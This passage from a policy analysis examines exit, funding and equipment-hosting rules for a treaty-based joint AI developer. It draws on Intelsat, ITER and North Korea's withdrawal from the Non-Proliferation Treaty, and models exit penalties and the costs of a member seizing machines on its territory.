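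Intelsat repaid departing investors, but they could still lose money. The Congressional Budget Office expected that if the United States withdrew, Comsat would get back the book value of its investment, which was lower than the market value. A joint AI developer could go further and keep all of a departing member's capital.

The most important exit rule is the one that decides whether a departing member can keep using the models. Intelsat let a former investor keep the rights it had already acquired. A similar clause in an AI treaty could let a departing member keep using the models and technical information it had received. The founders could instead allow members to use the models only on the developer's machines and prohibit them from taking copies. This would fail if one member controlled the machines or if someone stole a copy before the exit, and it would not stop engineers from using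 what they remembered.

The treaty could also continue to limit a country's own AI training for, say, five years after it left. To enforce this, the other members would need a way to detect a large training run and a penalty that the former member cared about.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a short notice period can do little when a government has already acquired most of what it needs. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, but suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the old notice and would leave the next day.

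The other parties have never agreed on whether North Korea is still legally a member. That uncertainty did not stop it from testing a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons and continued testing.

An AI treaty could deal with the notice problem by requiring a member that cancels or suspends its withdrawal to start the waiting period again if it later decides to leave. Taking back what the member had gained would be harder. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve a right to demand its return if the buyer left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a right would be difficult to enforce for AI models because a government could return one copy and hide another, whereas inspectors can count reactors and fuel rods.

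A joint AI developer would have one advantage over the nuclear treaty, which left each country's reactors in its own hands. The developer would own the models and could prevent any national government from ever getting a complete copy. But the country most likely to leave and build AI alone would be far richer than North Korea and much harder to isolate.

### Would a large state accept these terms?

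Harsh exit terms may keep the most important countries from joining, because a right to leave reassures governments that might be outvoted. The United States, for example, could stay out and continue developing AI through its own companies.

A simple calculation shows the limits of a penalty. Let G be what a government gains by joining rather than staying out, p the chance that it will later leave, and F the penalty for leaving. Joining is worthwhile when

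p × F < G.

If joining is worth 30 to a government and it sees a 20% chance that it will later leave, it will accept an exit penalty of up to 150. To deter it from leaving, the penalty must be larger than what it would gain by leaving. In the earlier example, a member that kept a copy of the latest model was 10 better off outside, so any additional penalty between 10 and 150 would deter it and still be acceptable when it joins.

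That range could disappear as the technology improves. If AGI were close and leaving would make the member 200 better off, a penalty of 150 would no longer stop it. A higher penalty might have kept it from joining. A government that thought it had a 50% chance of leaving would accept a penalty of at most 60.

The best reply to the objection is to reserve the harshest penalties for a former member that builds a rival, as Forethought suggests. A country that leaves only because of the cost could get its capital back in payments over five years, but would lose any remaining payments if it restarted its own advanced training. Governments that mainly worry about being trapped would have less to fear, and the remaining members could still punish the kind of departure that most threatened them.

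Two cases offer some support for this approach. The United States accepted falling influence in Intelsat because it wanted a quick agreement and a political victory over the Soviet Union. It also joined ITER under a treaty that barred members from leaving for ten years and required them to pay their share of construction even if they left. But Intelsat allowed members to leave after three months, and Congress cut the ITER money while the United States was still a member. Under American law, a later act of Congress can override a treaty. A government may therefore sign demanding terms because it expects to be able to ignore them.

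### The $100 billion case under two sets of rules

In the original case, the shortfall was $40 billion a year at first and fell to $20 billion once the other members replaced half the money.

The first package of rules deals only with money. The developer has a $40 billion reserve that its members have already paid for. If a member defaults, it loses its votes after three months, and after six months the developer can call on the other members for $20 billion a year.

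| Year of default | Missing contribution | Called from other members | Taken from the reserve | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | None |
| 2 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | $20 billion | None | $20 billion |

The developer eventually faces the same gap as before, but it has two years to prepare. It can honour its existing contracts, order fewer chips and look for new members. This makes a threat to stop paying much less frightening. But if the other members refuse to answer the calls, the reserve runs out after one year.

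These rules do almost nothing to stop the member from taking a copy of the models, ordering its companies to stop work or starting a rival laboratory. A second package therefore adds rules on access and exit. Members that don't pay lose access to the models after three months, and no government may hold a complete copy. A member that leaves and builds a rival forfeits its capital, and no member may host more than 25% of the developer's computing power.

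| Threat | Money rules only | Money, access and exit rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping payment | Much weaker for about two years | Weaker still, because the member also loses access |
| Leaving with a copy of the models | Unchanged | Weaker if security holds |
| Leaving to build a rival | Unchanged | More expensive, but still possible for a member with its own chips and engineers |
| Cutting off chips or lithography machines | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the developer has a stockpile or another supplier |
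| Ordering its companies to stop work | Unchanged | Weaker if other members can run the models and continue the research |
| Taking over the machines on its territory | Unchanged | Less damaging, but still possible |

A member can also offset the financial penalties by seizing equipment on its territory. Under the second package, the 40% member would forfeit its $30 billion share of the chips and its $16 billion share of the reserve, a total of $46 billion, if it left to build a rival. But if it hosted half the chips, it could seize $37.5 billion worth and reduce its net loss to $8.5 billion. If it hosted only a quarter, it could seize $18.75 billion worth and would still lose about $27 billion. A member that pays a large share should therefore host a smaller share of the equipment, so that the others hold more of its property than it holds of theirs.

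The limit on hosting also affects the balance of power after a split. A member that seized half the machines would have as much of the project's computing power as all the other members combined, while a member that seized a quarter would have one-third as much as the others. The real balance might be worse for the remaining members, since the departing member's companies could have data centres of their own.

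No treaty rule can physically prevent a seizure. ITER's treaty bars the host from leaving, but that clause is unlikely to stop a government willing to send in the police. Intelsat was less vulnerable because its satellites were in orbit. Shared kill switches could make seized AI data centres useless for a time, although the host's engineers might eventually bypass them or replace the disabled parts.

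The project could continue without the host's permission if it had enough spare machines in other countries. If one country hosts half of all the machines, the developer needs twice as much computing power as it uses to continue at full strength without that country. If no country hosts more than a quarter, it needs only a third more than it uses. For a developer with a chip budget of $50 billion a year, the spare machines would cost another $50 billion in the first case and about $17 billion in the second.
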